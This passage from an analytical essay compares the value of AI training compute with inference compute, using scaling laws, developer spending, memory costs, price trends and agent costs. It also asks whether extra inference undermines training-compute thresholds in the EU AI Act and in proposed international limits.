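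These calculations rely on a formula fitted mostly to models with fewer than 100 training tokens per parameter. To test the formula at higher ratios, Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters. Loss kept falling up to 10,000 tokens per parameter in the smallest model and up to 1,000 in the larger models trained that far, but more slowly than a formula fitted only to runs at ordinary ratios would predict. The best model for a heavily used service is therefore probably somewhat larger than these calculations suggest.

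Counting FLOP can also understate the case for a small model, because hardware runs inefficiently when it generates tokens one at a time. Suppose a developer wants the quality of a compute-optimal 70-billion-parameter model and expects to serve 2 trillion tokens. Choosing the smaller model that minimizes compute saves only about 1% of the FLOP, but the compute-optimal model costs 36% more in dollars than the cheapest model of equal quality.

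Developers overtrain heavily. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, or 1,875 per parameter, about 94 times the compute-optimal ratio of 20.

### Training a model for repeated sampling

Sardana and colleagues assume that extra inference comes only from more requests. Roberts and colleagues also let the model answer each request k times, and call the result Train-to-Test scaling laws. One of their two formulas adds a term to the Chinchilla law:

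L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b + G/k^γ

Here L is the average of −log(pass@k) over the questions in a task. With one sample, the new term is a constant and the formula has the same form as Chinchilla's.

Each sample takes about 2N FLOP per token, so an inference budget of C FLOP per token allows k = C/(2N) samples. A fixed training compute T likewise allows D = T/(6N) training tokens. Substituting both leaves only the model size to choose, and the loss is lowest when

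a · A/N^a = b · B/D^b + γ · G/k^γ

The left side is the benefit of a slightly larger model, and the right side is the harm from less data and fewer samples. Without the last term, this is the ordinary condition for compute-optimal training. The last term adds to the harm, so the best model is smaller and is trained on more data.

Their other formula predicts pass@k directly, using the loss to estimate both the average chance of success and how widely that chance varies between questions. Roberts and colleagues fitted both formulas to 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters, trained on roughly 50 million to 120 billion tokens. They used eight tasks, four of them public benchmarks and four of them sets of short questions written by language models. Both formulas favored heavy overtraining, and the one that predicts pass@k favored it more.

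Roberts and colleagues tested the formulas by fitting them to the 85 models with ordinary amounts of data, then predicting the scores of the 21 overtrained ones. The average error was 2.8% for the formula with the G term and 8.4% for the other, and both somewhat overestimated the models' performance. This is good evidence that the formulas hold for small models. Roberts and colleagues also extend them to 10²⁵ FLOP of training, about 400,000 times the largest training budget they tested, where the recommendation is much less certain.

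Some of the overtrained models' wins over compute-optimal ones mean little because both scores were near zero. On ARC-Easy, a set of elementary science questions, the overtrained model scored 0.14% and the compute-optimal one 0.07%. The result is more convincing after fine-tuning on the task, when the best overtrained model scored 8.2% and the best compute-optimal one 3.4%. Fine-tuning somewhat reduced the recommended amount of overtraining, which fits earlier findings that overtrained models are harder to fine-tune.

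Roberts and colleagues set the inference budget per token served, without accounting for the number of tasks, so their method finds the best model for two separate budgets but does not divide one budget between them. In their main comparison, training took 2.56 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and inference 2 × 10⁹ per token. At that rate, serving a million tokens would take less than 0.01% as much compute as training, while serving 10 trillion would take about 780 times as much. By Erdil's rule at r = 1, a developer serving a million tokens should use far more samples, while one serving 10 trillion should train more and sample less.

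Pass@k assumes a perfect checker, which is also unrealistic for a task like LAMBADA, because anyone who can recognize the right last word has little need for the model. If users must rely on a majority vote instead, the case for a very small model is weaker.

### What this changes in measuring an enhancement

Most measurements of repeated sampling use models that developers trained to answer once. These models are larger than they should be for sampling, so their exchange rates understate what sampling could do. Suppose one model has 1 billion parameters and is trained on 20 billion tokens, and another has 250 million parameters and is trained on 80 billion tokens. Both take the same training compute. If the larger model is right in 8% of its attempts and the smaller in 5%, the larger is the better choice for single answers.

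The inference compute for ten attempts by the larger model is enough for forty by the smaller one. If every question is equally hard and a checker can recognize correct answers, the larger model solves 57% of the questions and the smaller one solves 87%. The larger model would need about 25 attempts to reach 87%, which is 2.5 times the inference compute, or 0.4 OOMs more. If sampling at that level replaced one OOM of training, a researcher who tested only the larger model would overestimate the exchange rate by 0.4.

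The right baseline also changes when a developer expects heavy use, because they would overtrain the plain model too. The compute-equivalent gain instead compares the enhanced model with a plain one that is compute-optimal for training alone. In Sardana and colleagues' example with an inference demand of 2 trillion tokens, the compute-optimal 13-billion-parameter model takes 10²³ FLOP over its lifetime, and an overtrained model of equal quality takes 8.3 × 10²². An enhanced model that reached the same quality for 9 × 10²² would use less compute than the first but more than the second. Comparing against a compute-optimal model therefore favors the enhancement, while testing sampling on a model built for single answers puts it at a disadvantage.

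### How developers divide their compute

Erdil's article starts from a rough estimate for OpenAI. In early 2024, chief executive Sam Altman said the company generated about 100 billion tokens a day, which is about 36 trillion a year. If a model is trained on 10 trillion tokens, and each training token takes three times as much compute as an inference token, then training takes about as much compute as a year of inference.

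Financial figures published since then add detail. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's spending in 2024 and Anthropic's in 2025 from press reports. For the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, it used the documents they published when they listed their shares in January 2026. The 2025 figures for OpenAI come from audited accounts that the journalist Ed Zitron describes in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. These figures cover only OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, with those booked under cost of revenue counted as inference.

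| Developer and period | Research and development compute | Inference compute | Research and development share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5.0 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $10.6 billion | $6.0 billion | 64% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

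Taken at face value, Anthropic's split would be the best one at an exchange rate of 1.5, which is close to the measured rates, and Z.ai's would be the best at a rate of 20. Z.ai had only $27 million of revenue in that half-year, so its split probably reflects spending ahead of demand.

However, research and development compute covers much more than training released models. Epoch AI estimates that only about $500 million of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on it in 2024 went to final training runs, with the rest going to experiments, synthetic data and other research. If only the final runs are counted, training's share falls from 74% to 22%. The measured exchange rates generally use the compute of the final run, so 22% is the better figure to compare with the rule. But producing a model also requires some experiments, so its true training cost is higher. The even split that the rule recommends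 at r = 1 lies between the two figures.

The cost of inference appears to have grown well beyond that of final training runs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about $4 billion of inference compute between August and December 2025. That is eight times the cost of all its final training runs in 2024. GPT-5 was OpenAI's main model during those months, but the estimate covers all the models it offered.

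Comparing spending within one year also understates inference's share at a growing company, because much of that year's research goes into models that people will use later. If we compare OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 with its inference payments in 2025, research is about 45% of the two combined.

The companies' accounts are not fully comparable either. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models also run on cloud providers' own services. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, Anthropic pays for that compute, while OpenAI did not before 2026. The table therefore understates OpenAI's inference share relative to Anthropic's.

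Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and finds that this spending is growing about fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. These totals do not separate training from inference.

Developers also have a reason to train more than Erdil's rule implies. The rule minimizes the compute needed for a given performance, but a company trying to win customers may want the best model it can afford. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, the chip analyst Dylan Patel said that $10 spent on inference capacity can now bring in $50 of revenue, which a developer can put into training.

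## What should count as the cost of inference?

Most of the exchange rates so far measure inference in FLOP, at about 2N per token for a model with N parameters, or in tokens. Both measures are convenient for comparing training with inference, but they badly understate the resources that long outputs use. They also leave out price and waiting time, which matter most to a buyer.

### Long outputs and memory

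While a model writes, it stores a set of values for every earlier token in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them. For each new token, the chip has to read the whole cache from memory and do the arithmetic that compares the new token with all the earlier ones. Both take longer as the cache grows, but the reading usually takes more time because chips do arithmetic much faster than they read memory.

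The chip also has to read the model's parameters, but when it serves many users at once, one reading serves them all. Each user's cache is different and needs its own reading. Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Kinetics*, therefore leave out the parameter reading and convert the cache reading into the FLOP the chip could have done in the same time. With a short prompt, an output of L tokens costs about

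2NL + h · S · L² + I · S · L²

where S is the number of stored values per token, h is the number of times the model uses each one, and I is the number of FLOP the chip can do in the time it takes to read one byte. The first term is the usual 2N per token. The other two grow with the square of the length.

Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, has a cache that takes 4.5 GB for 32,000 tokens, or 0.14 GB per thousand. The table assumes a chip that can do 300 FLOP in the time it takes to read one byte, which is roughly right for a recent data-center chip. It shows what the next token requires, in billions of FLOP or the equivalent in reading time.

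| Part of the cost | After 1,000 tokens | After 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic with the parameters (2N) | 16 | 16 |
| Attention arithmetic | 0.6 | 19 |
| Reading the cache | 42 | 1,350 |
| Total | 59 | 1,385 |

The two tokens cost the same under the 2N rule. The later one costs about twice as much if we count all the arithmetic, and about 24 times as much if we also count memory.

Cache reading changes exchange rates for models that think at length. Once it dominates inference, a chain of thought ten times as long uses nearly a hundred times as much chip time, so a same-model rate of 1 in tokens becomes almost 2 in chip time. Repeated sampling largely avoids the problem because each new sample starts from a short context.

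### Small models look worse

Sadhukhan and colleagues used this formula to recalculate which model gives the best accuracy for a given inference budget. They tested Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on the 2024 and 2025 AIME contests and on 50 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, with NVIDIA's B200 chip as the reference hardware. They varied either the length of a single chain of thought or the number of samples, assuming a perfect checker for the samples.

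When cost was counted in FLOP, every model size was the best choice for some budget. When memory was included, the 14B model beat the 4B and 8B models even at accuracies below 40%, and the 0.6B model was the best choice only where accuracy was negligible. Below 14 billion parameters, it was generally better to use extra inference resources on a larger model than on longer answers or more samples. Choosing models this way reached the same accuracy with as little as a third of the resources.

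Small models lose their advantage because cache size shrinks much more slowly than parameter count. Qwen3-0.6B takes up 1.2 GB, but its cache for 32,000 tokens takes up 3.5 GB. Qwen3-32B has more than 50 times the parameters, and its cache for the same number of tokens is 8 GB. Across the family, doubling the parameters increases the cache by only 18%. Under the old count, 8,000 tokens from the 14B model are equivalent to 24,000 from the 4B model, which is enough to finish most tasks. When quadratic memory costs are included, they are equivalent to only about 9,000 tokens from the 4B model.

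The gap between the same-model and larger-model rates shrinks for the same reason. In FLOP, the gap is 0.5 OOM for compute-optimal models, because ten times the training compute makes them about 3.2 times larger. A Qwen3 model 3.2 times larger has a cache only about 1.3 times larger, so if cache reading dominates, the gap is about 0.12 OOM. The measured advantage of small models in FLOP-matched comparisons therefore depends partly on using FLOP, which leaves out most of their running cost.

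The threshold of 14 billion parameters is specific to Qwen3. In a family of models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the 7B model was the best choice over most of the range, because its cache takes 1.75 GB per 32,000 tokens, against 6 GB for the 14B model. Sadhukhan and colleagues calculated costs from their formula instead of timing a complete service. They also left out training compute, and counting it would favor smaller models. On a personal computer serving one user, reading the parameters can be the main cost, so small models may again be the better choice.

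Developers can also lower the cost of inference with sparse attention, in which the model reads only the parts of its cache that seem most relevant to the next token. One practical version reached the same accuracy with 8.6 times fewer resources, and sparse attention again made small models the best choice for a wider range of budgets. An exchange rate measured in chip time therefore applies only to a particular model design and way of running it.

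### Equal FLOP, unequal waiting time

A model can write 32,000 tokens as one long chain of thought or as 16 separate answers of 2,000 tokens. By the 2N rule, both take the same compute. But each token in a chain depends on the ones before it, so at 100 tokens per second the chain takes 320 seconds. The model can generate the 16 answers in parallel in about 20 seconds, or somewhat longer if they slow each other down.

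By the formula above, Qwen3-8B also reads less memory for the 16 separate answers, about 4,500 GB of cache compared with about 72,000 GB for the chain. Including arithmetic, the total for the separate answers is about a twelfth of the total for the chain. The separate answers may not be as useful, though, because the model can correct its mistakes within a chain, while separate answers need a checker or a vote.

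Adding chips does little to speed up a chain of reasoning. Zhao, LV and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Scaling the Right Thing?*, ran reasoning models on 500 MATH problems with outputs of 1,000 to 16,000 tokens. Splitting a 14-billion-parameter model across four GPUs made it only 1.7 times as fast on average, so each answer used about 2.4 times as much GPU time. A 1.5-billion-parameter model became slower when split. Zhao and colleagues suggest this is because the GPUs have to keep synchronizing.

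Speculative decoding worked better. A simple predictor guesses the next few tokens, here five, and the model checks them all at once. This reduced waiting time and GPU time per token, although the gains were erratic for the 14B model. A FLOP count would not show this benefit, because the technique does not reduce the arithmetic for each token the model keeps.

### The falling price of a score

A price in dollars reflects memory, hardware and idle time as well as arithmetic. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) estimates how fast the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell between April 2024 and November 2025. It calculates the price of running each model on a benchmark by multiplying the number of tokens the model used by the lowest price per token that any provider charged at the time.

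The table shows how many times cheaper it became each year to reach the same score. A model counts as best-value if no earlier model was both cheaper and more accurate.

| Test | Best-value models | 90% confidence interval | All models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3 | 2.4–11.5 | 3.8 |
| Mock AIME | 11.7 | 5.3–25.9 | 7.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7 | 0.7–32 | 1.6 |

The estimate for software repairs comes from only 13 price points and is compatible with no decline. How fast prices fell also depended on the score. On GPQA Diamond, the price of reaching the highest range of scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest range fell 1.7-fold.

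To find out how much of the decline came from better technology, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models. Any company can run these, so competition should keep their prices close to cost. Their prices fell about 4.6-fold a year on both GPQA Diamond and the mock AIME. Chips of the same performance became about 30% cheaper each year, which leaves roughly a threefold yearly improvement from better models and software.

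Running the most capable models became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year, because they were larger and reasoned for longer. On GPQA Diamond, scores among the best-value models rose about half as fast when the regression held price constant, so roughly half of the measured progress was associated with spending more per question.

The price per token cannot show the cost of an enhancement that works by writing more tokens. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the price per token at equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, but the cost per answer can rise even as the price per token falls. Suppose an older model charges $10 per million tokens and writes 1,000 tokens per answer, while a newer one charges $2 and writes 10,000. The newer model's tokens cost a fifth as much, but each answer costs two cents instead of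 one.

Token prices can also mislead in the opposite direction, rising while the cost of reaching a given score falls. GPT-5.2 matched o4-mini's FrontierMath score with 8.6 times fewer tokens, but Epoch AI estimates that doing so still cost about a third as much, so each token must have cost nearly three times as much as o4-mini's.

### What cheaper inference does for an enhancement

An enhancement mainly adds to the cost of inference, so it becomes more attractive if inference gets cheaper faster than training does. For the GSM8K verifier, the gain corrected for running cost was 0.26 when the plain model's lifetime inference cost as much as its training. If inference becomes three times cheaper relative to training, the corrected gain rises to 0.51, and a second threefold drop raises it to 1.24. With one such drop a year, the verifier would go from a poor choice to a good one in a little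 under two years.

That pace is probably optimistic. Better chips make training cheaper too, and some of the threefold yearly improvement comes from small models matching larger ones, which also reduces training compute. Only improvements specific to inference, such as speculative decoding or a smaller cache, change the comparison directly.

Market prices in 2026 moved in the enhancement's favor. *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the effective price firms paid for tokens fell 41% between March and September. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that token prices and GPU rental prices moved in opposite directions during the year, so renting the chips for a training run became more expensive. But tokens and GPU rentals are different products, and token prices can fall because providers accept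 lower margins.

Heavier use can cancel the benefit of cheaper inference. If inference becomes ten times cheaper and people use the model ten times as much, total spending on inference stays the same, and so does the corrected gain.

### Are agents' longest tasks getting more expensive?

METR measures AI agents by their time horizon, the length of task an agent completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Horizons have grown exponentially for years. Ord argues in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025) that this trend could mislead forecasters if the cost of reaching each new horizon grows even faster.

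He defines an agent's hourly cost as the agent's cost for a task at its time horizon, divided by the hours a person would need for that task. If an agent has a two-hour horizon and a task of that length costs $20, its hourly cost is $10. He read these costs off a METR chart that shows how each agent's horizon grows with spending and then levels off. The human engineers on the chart cost $120 an hour.

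Each agent's hourly cost is lowest at a point Ord calls its sweet spot. That cost ranged from 40 cents for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for o3. Agents cost much more per hour near their limits. Grok 4 reached $13 an hour where its curve began to level off, and o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of 1.5 hours. Agents with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord concludes that agents may be able to do the longest tasks well before using them for those tasks is affordable.

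*Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, Ryan Greenblatt's February 2026 reply for Redwood Research, separates two reasons an agent may use more compute. The task may be larger, in which case it would also take a person longer, or the agent may use more compute relative to what a person would cost for the same task. Greenblatt counts only the second as inference scaling, because only the second brings AI labor closer to costing more than human labor. He therefore measures cost as a share of what a person would charge.

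The choice of measure can reverse the conclusion about a model. Suppose a new model replaces an older one, with these invented costs:

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Longest task it completes half the time | 30 minutes | 8 hours |
| Cost of one attempt | $1 | $10 |
| Cost of a person at $120 an hour | $60 | $960 |
| Share of human cost | 1.7% | 1.0% |

The newer model's cost is more than a third lower as a share of human cost, even though it costs ten times as much per task. The trend can look unsustainable when judged by cost per task alone.

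Ord's hourly cost adjusts for the length of the task, and dividing it by the human cost of $120 an hour gives Greenblatt's share. The two therefore largely agree on what to measure, but disagree about whether it is rising. Some of Ord's figures meet Greenblatt's definition of inference scaling. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, or $9.75 and $240 per task. A task 2.7 times as long therefore cost 25 times as much, and the share of human cost rose from 11% to 100%. But this compares one model at two levels of spending. Greenblatt expects each new model to extend the range in which cost grows only in proportion to task length, and he suspects that most progress in 2025 came from extending that range.

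Greenblatt illustrated his argument with invented data, so it shows what to look for but doesn't settle the question. He accepts that some gains came from spending more relative to human cost, probably including the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad. For tasks that are easy to check, he expects a wide range in which, for example, eight times the compute doubles the time horizon, so inference cost as a share of human cost rises fourfold.

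Ord's evidence for a rising share is weak too. METR estimated the costs of OpenAI's newer models from those of o1, and Ord suspects these estimates are several times too high. His method probably also overstates the cost of a typical task, because a spending limit has to cover the most expensive successes, while many tasks near the horizon cost much less. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), he calls his result weak evidence of a noisy trend.

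Even if the share rises for new models, it may not stay high. Epoch AI's reply to Ord gives the example of a task that costs $50,000 when an AI first manages it. If costs fall tenfold a year, the task costs $500 two years later. At that rate, o3's cost of $350 an hour would fall to a tenth of the human price in about a year and a half, or in two years if costs fell fivefold a year. The decline could slow, because very small models may never make good agents, and benchmarks may overstate the abilities of models distilled from larger ones.

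### Which measure for which question?

FLOP is a suitable unit for a developer dividing compute between training and inference, since both use the same kind of chip. FLOP counts also stay comparable from year to year, while prices change with profit margins and the supply of chips. For long outputs, however, the developer should count chip time, including the time spent reading memory. Counting only FLOP would favor small models and long chains of thought too much.

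A buyer needs to know the price per solved task. An agent that costs $10 per attempt and succeeds half the time costs $20 per success, plus the time someone spends finding the failures. Waiting time may also rule out the cheapest option. Researchers, unlike buyers, need to know why a price fell. On the mock AIME, prices fell 11.7-fold a year among all the best-value models but only 4.7-fold among the open-weight ones, so part of the decline probably came from competition rather than better technology.

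Predicting whether AI will take over work, or change how much of it people do, requires knowing the cost of inference as a share of the cost of human labor. IMD, a business school, reports that Uber used up its 2026 AI budget in four months after 5,000 engineers adopted a coding agent costing $500 to $2,000 per person per month. At $120 an hour, an engineer working 160 hours a month costs $19,200, so the agent adds between 3% and 10% to that cost. The spending far exceeded Uber's budget, but it would pay for itself if the agent made engineers about 10% more productive.

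## Can inference compute carry a model past a training-compute threshold?

Some AI rules apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of compute. If extra inference compute can replace some training compute, a model below the threshold could perform as well as one above it without being subject to those rules.

### Why rules count training compute

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission, gives four reasons for using training compute as a proxy for a model's capability. Capability tends to rise with training compute. Developers can estimate the compute before training starts, and outsiders such as cloud providers can check it. Compute also tracks cost, so a threshold mostly affects developers with a lot of money.

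The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce any serious risks, report incidents and protect the model against cyberattack. The Commission can also apply these duties to a model below the threshold because of its capabilities. The threshold was still 10²⁵ FLOP as of July 2026, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*.

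The Act tells the Commission to update the threshold as technology changes. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update but that the Commission had not committed to one. Tens of models were expected to pass the 10²⁵ threshold within months.

The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI, proposes much lower limits as part of an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence until developers can build it safely. According to Ruiloba Portilla, the agreement would require approval and oversight for training runs above 10²² FLOP and prohibit runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. It would also set a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for post-training, the training that follows a model's initial training.

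Inference compute affects these two kinds of threshold differently. The EU's threshold is meant to identify models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and Erben and colleagues recommend using such thresholds to identify the top 10 to 20 models. If every developer uses more inference, their models' ranking may hardly change. MIRI's limits are meant to keep all models below a dangerous level, so any capability that inference adds to a permitted model weakens those limits.

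### Ord's argument

In his February 2025 essay for Forethought, Ord converts inference into training with a rule of thumb:

effective OOMs = OOMs of pretraining + 0.7 × OOMs of inference

This is an exchange rate of 1/0.7, or 1.43. His example is a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that uses 10,000 times as much inference and performs like one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP. His rule gives a slightly lower figure, about 10²⁶·⁸, because four orders of magnitude of inference are worth 2.8 of training. He concluded that inference threatened to break the whole approach of regulating by training compute.

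Ord's more cautious revised version, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), argues that inference complicates training-compute thresholds but that regulators need not abandon them. Models with the most training can use extra inference too, and the gains from it often level off after a few orders of magnitude.

Ord expects developers to push that plateau further out. His evidence is that OpenAI's o3 used 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. But the two models were trained differently, so the comparison doesn't show that o1-mini would have matched o3 with the same amount of compute.

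### How much inference would it take?

The table uses exchange rates of 1.2 and 1.5, close to the figures from Ruiloba Portilla's token counts and from AlphaCode. Both are same-model rates, so the multiples show how much more inference a model would need than it uses for a single plain answer.

| Training to replace | Example | Multiple at r = 1.2 | Multiple at r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 OOM | From 10²⁴ to the EU's 10²⁵ | 16 | 32 |
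| 2 OOMs | From MIRI's 10²² to its 10²⁴ | 250 | 1,000 |
| 3 OOMs | Ord's example, from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ | 4,000 | 32,000 |

Ord's multiple of 10,000 is within the range in the last row, so his rate is reasonable. His assumption that gains continue that far is weaker.

Inference compute can realistically replace one OOM of training compute, since reasoning models have gained about that much on science and mathematics tests. Two OOMs is more than most single techniques in Villalobos and Atkinson's survey could replace, and three is the upper end of the survey's limit of 2 to 3 OOMs for combined techniques. Repeated sampling can replace three OOMs by itself when checking answers takes little compute, but only with a million times as much inference compute, which is a hundred times Ord's figure.

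Today's models have also used up part of this range. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking wrote 20 to 60 times as many tokens as its predecessor, which is more than the first row requires. A reasoning model therefore has less to gain from more inference compute than a model that answers directly. On some tasks, such as the health conversations in HealthBench, no realistic multiple of inference compute is enough.

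### The case that thresholds still work

Ruiloba Portilla tested Ord's argument on four benchmarks of science, mathematics, expert knowledge and reasoning about long documents. Gains from using more tokens flattened for models released in every half-year, and models with more training scored higher at any given token budget. On the long-document test, models trained with 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP needed about ten times as many tokens as those trained with 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP to reach the same score.

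If this pattern holds, the amount of training limits what a model can do even with more inference, so limiting training still limits capability. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that thresholds remain useful but should allow for the gain from inference. For example, if inference reliably adds the equivalent of a tenfold increase in training compute, a regulator who wants no model to exceed what 10²⁴ FLOP of training achieves without extra inference would have to set the limit at 10²³ FLOP.

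The case would weaken if newer models kept improving up to much larger token budgets, and there are signs that they do. The budget at which scores peak has generally grown over time, although the gain per tenfold increase in tokens shows no consistent trend. Ruiloba Portilla thinks there is too little data to tell whether diminishing returns are becoming less severe for a given amount of training.

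The analysis also leaves out repeated sampling with filtering, which has the longest range of any technique in the 2023 survey. Its benchmarks consist mostly of questions with short answers, while many dangerous tasks require an agent to act over many steps. The plateau is harder to find on such tasks. McFadyen and colleagues found that all six models they tested on TerminalBench were still improving at 10 million tokens, and that all ten tested on short hacking challenges were still improving at 50 million. Performance on these tasks may still plateau at larger budgets.

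### A few tasks or millions of users

The total cost of a large inference multiple depends on how many answers use it. Suppose an ordinary answer costs one cent. At 1,000 times the inference, it costs $10. Someone with a hundred important tasks then pays $1,000, while a service with a million users who each ask ten questions a day pays $100 million a day. At 30,000 times, the person pays $30,000 and the service pays $3 billion a day.

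Ord calculates that if a model uses 100 times as much inference compute, the same chips can run only 1% as many copies. The model's immediate effect on the economy would be much smaller than that of an equally capable model that needed no extra inference. A training threshold therefore still restricts what a developer can offer to the public, even if extra inference could lift a smaller model to the level of one above the threshold.

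The threshold gives less protection against someone who needs only a few successes. Ord points out that using more inference compute makes stolen or openly released models less attractive to a company that wants to serve many customers, because it would still have to pay for the inference. But it also makes more of these models capable enough for someone who wants help with a single attack.

How much an attacker gains from extra inference compute also depends on whether they can check the answers. A hacker can run an exploit and see whether it works, so thousands of attempts are useful. Ord's example of misuse is information about chemical or biological weapons, where testing each answer would be slow, expensive and dangerous. Repeated sampling should replace much less training compute in that case.

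### Inference inside the laboratory

Ord's second concern is inference that a developer uses to make training data. The developer gives a model extra inference to improve its answers, trains a new model to produce answers of that quality directly, and repeats the process with the new model. AlphaGo Zero improved this way, over about 1,160 rounds by Ord's estimate. The developer pays for the extra inference once, and afterwards every user gets the improvement at the ordinary cost per answer, so the cost of serving millions of users no longer limits the gain.

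Whether this evades a threshold depends on which compute the rule counts. If a developer generates k answers for each one it keeps, generation takes 2Nk FLOP per token kept, and learning from that token takes 6N. Generation therefore uses k/3 times as much compute as learning. At k = 100, a rule that counts only the learning step misses 97% of the compute.

The Commission's guidelines close this gap by requiring developers to count the compute used to generate synthetic data, as PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports. Ord still worries that a laboratory could improve a model for a long time without outsiders knowing, because he reads the Act as requiring oversight only once a model is on the EU market. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, disputes this reading and argues that the Act may also cover models that companies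 never release.

The guidelines may leave a different gap for companies that modify someone else's model. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, the threshold for a modification is a third of the original model's training compute. Reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1-Zero took 3.75% as much compute as its pretraining, so a company could add similar reasoning training to an open model and stay far below the threshold.

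It is unclear how far developers have taken the full loop. Ord wrote in October 2025 that no laboratory had visibly made it work for language models, which he took as a reason for doubt. Ruiloba Portilla finds that the conditions for it are improving, because models are getting smaller relative to their training compute and inference is getting cheaper. The cost of running Artificial Analysis's combined benchmark at a given score fell 73-fold a year by one calculation and 27-fold by another. Cheap inference makes synthetic data affordable, but that is not evidence that each round produces a better model.

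### How evaluators choose an inference budget

Regulators could also test capabilities directly. Ord suggests basing thresholds on such tests, run with large inference budgets, and notes that the EU's code of practice already requires developers to account for inference compute. A test's result would then depend on how much inference the evaluator allows.

*More compute, more capability* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), measured how much this matters for hacking. AISI's time horizon requires an 80% success rate, compared with 50% for METR's. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased the best models' horizon from about 2 hours to 14. Earlier tests at the smaller budget had found that the horizon doubled every 4.7 months. At that pace, a sevenfold increase would take about 13 months.

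Progress over the past year also appeared about 60% faster with a budget of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million, because newer models gained more from the extra tokens.

Some of this effect comes from giving the agent enough tokens to finish, rather than from inference replacing training. AISI found that the tokens an agent needs grow roughly in proportion to the time a person would need, so a low cap stops the agent before it can finish a long task. In one simulated attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with a budget below 30 million tokens. A larger model might have run out of tokens too. Whether the extra tokens replace training or just let the agent finish, an evaluator who sets too low a budget will underestimate what the model can do.

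AISI still uses the 2.5-million-token cap to track progress because, without it, models succeed so often on the existing tasks that their time horizons cannot be calculated. A fixed cap also allows fair comparisons between models, but the resulting score is not an upper limit on what a model can do.

To find a suitable budget, evaluators can check whether the score is still rising. McFadyen and colleagues compare the score at the full budget with the score at half of it and convert the difference to points per tenfold increase in budget. They treat a rate below one point as a plateau. For example, if doubling the budget to 50 million tokens adds two points, the rate is 2/log₁₀(2), or about 6.6 points per tenfold increase, so the test stopped too early.

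Another method is to find the budget with the lowest cost per success. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026), a study with the security company Irregular, found that this cost falls and then rises as the budget grows. In an invented example, $1 attempts that succeed 2% of the time cost $50 per success, $10 attempts that succeed 30% of the time cost about $33, and $60 attempts that succeed 40% of the time cost $150, so the $10 budget is the most economical.

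But the most economical budget can be too small for a safety test. In the same study, models needed an increase from 10 million to 50 million tokens to solve about 8% of AISI's tasks. An attempt at the larger budget cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. An attacker with a valuable target could easily pay many times that, so evaluators testing for dangerous capabilities should base the budget on what an attacker could afford.
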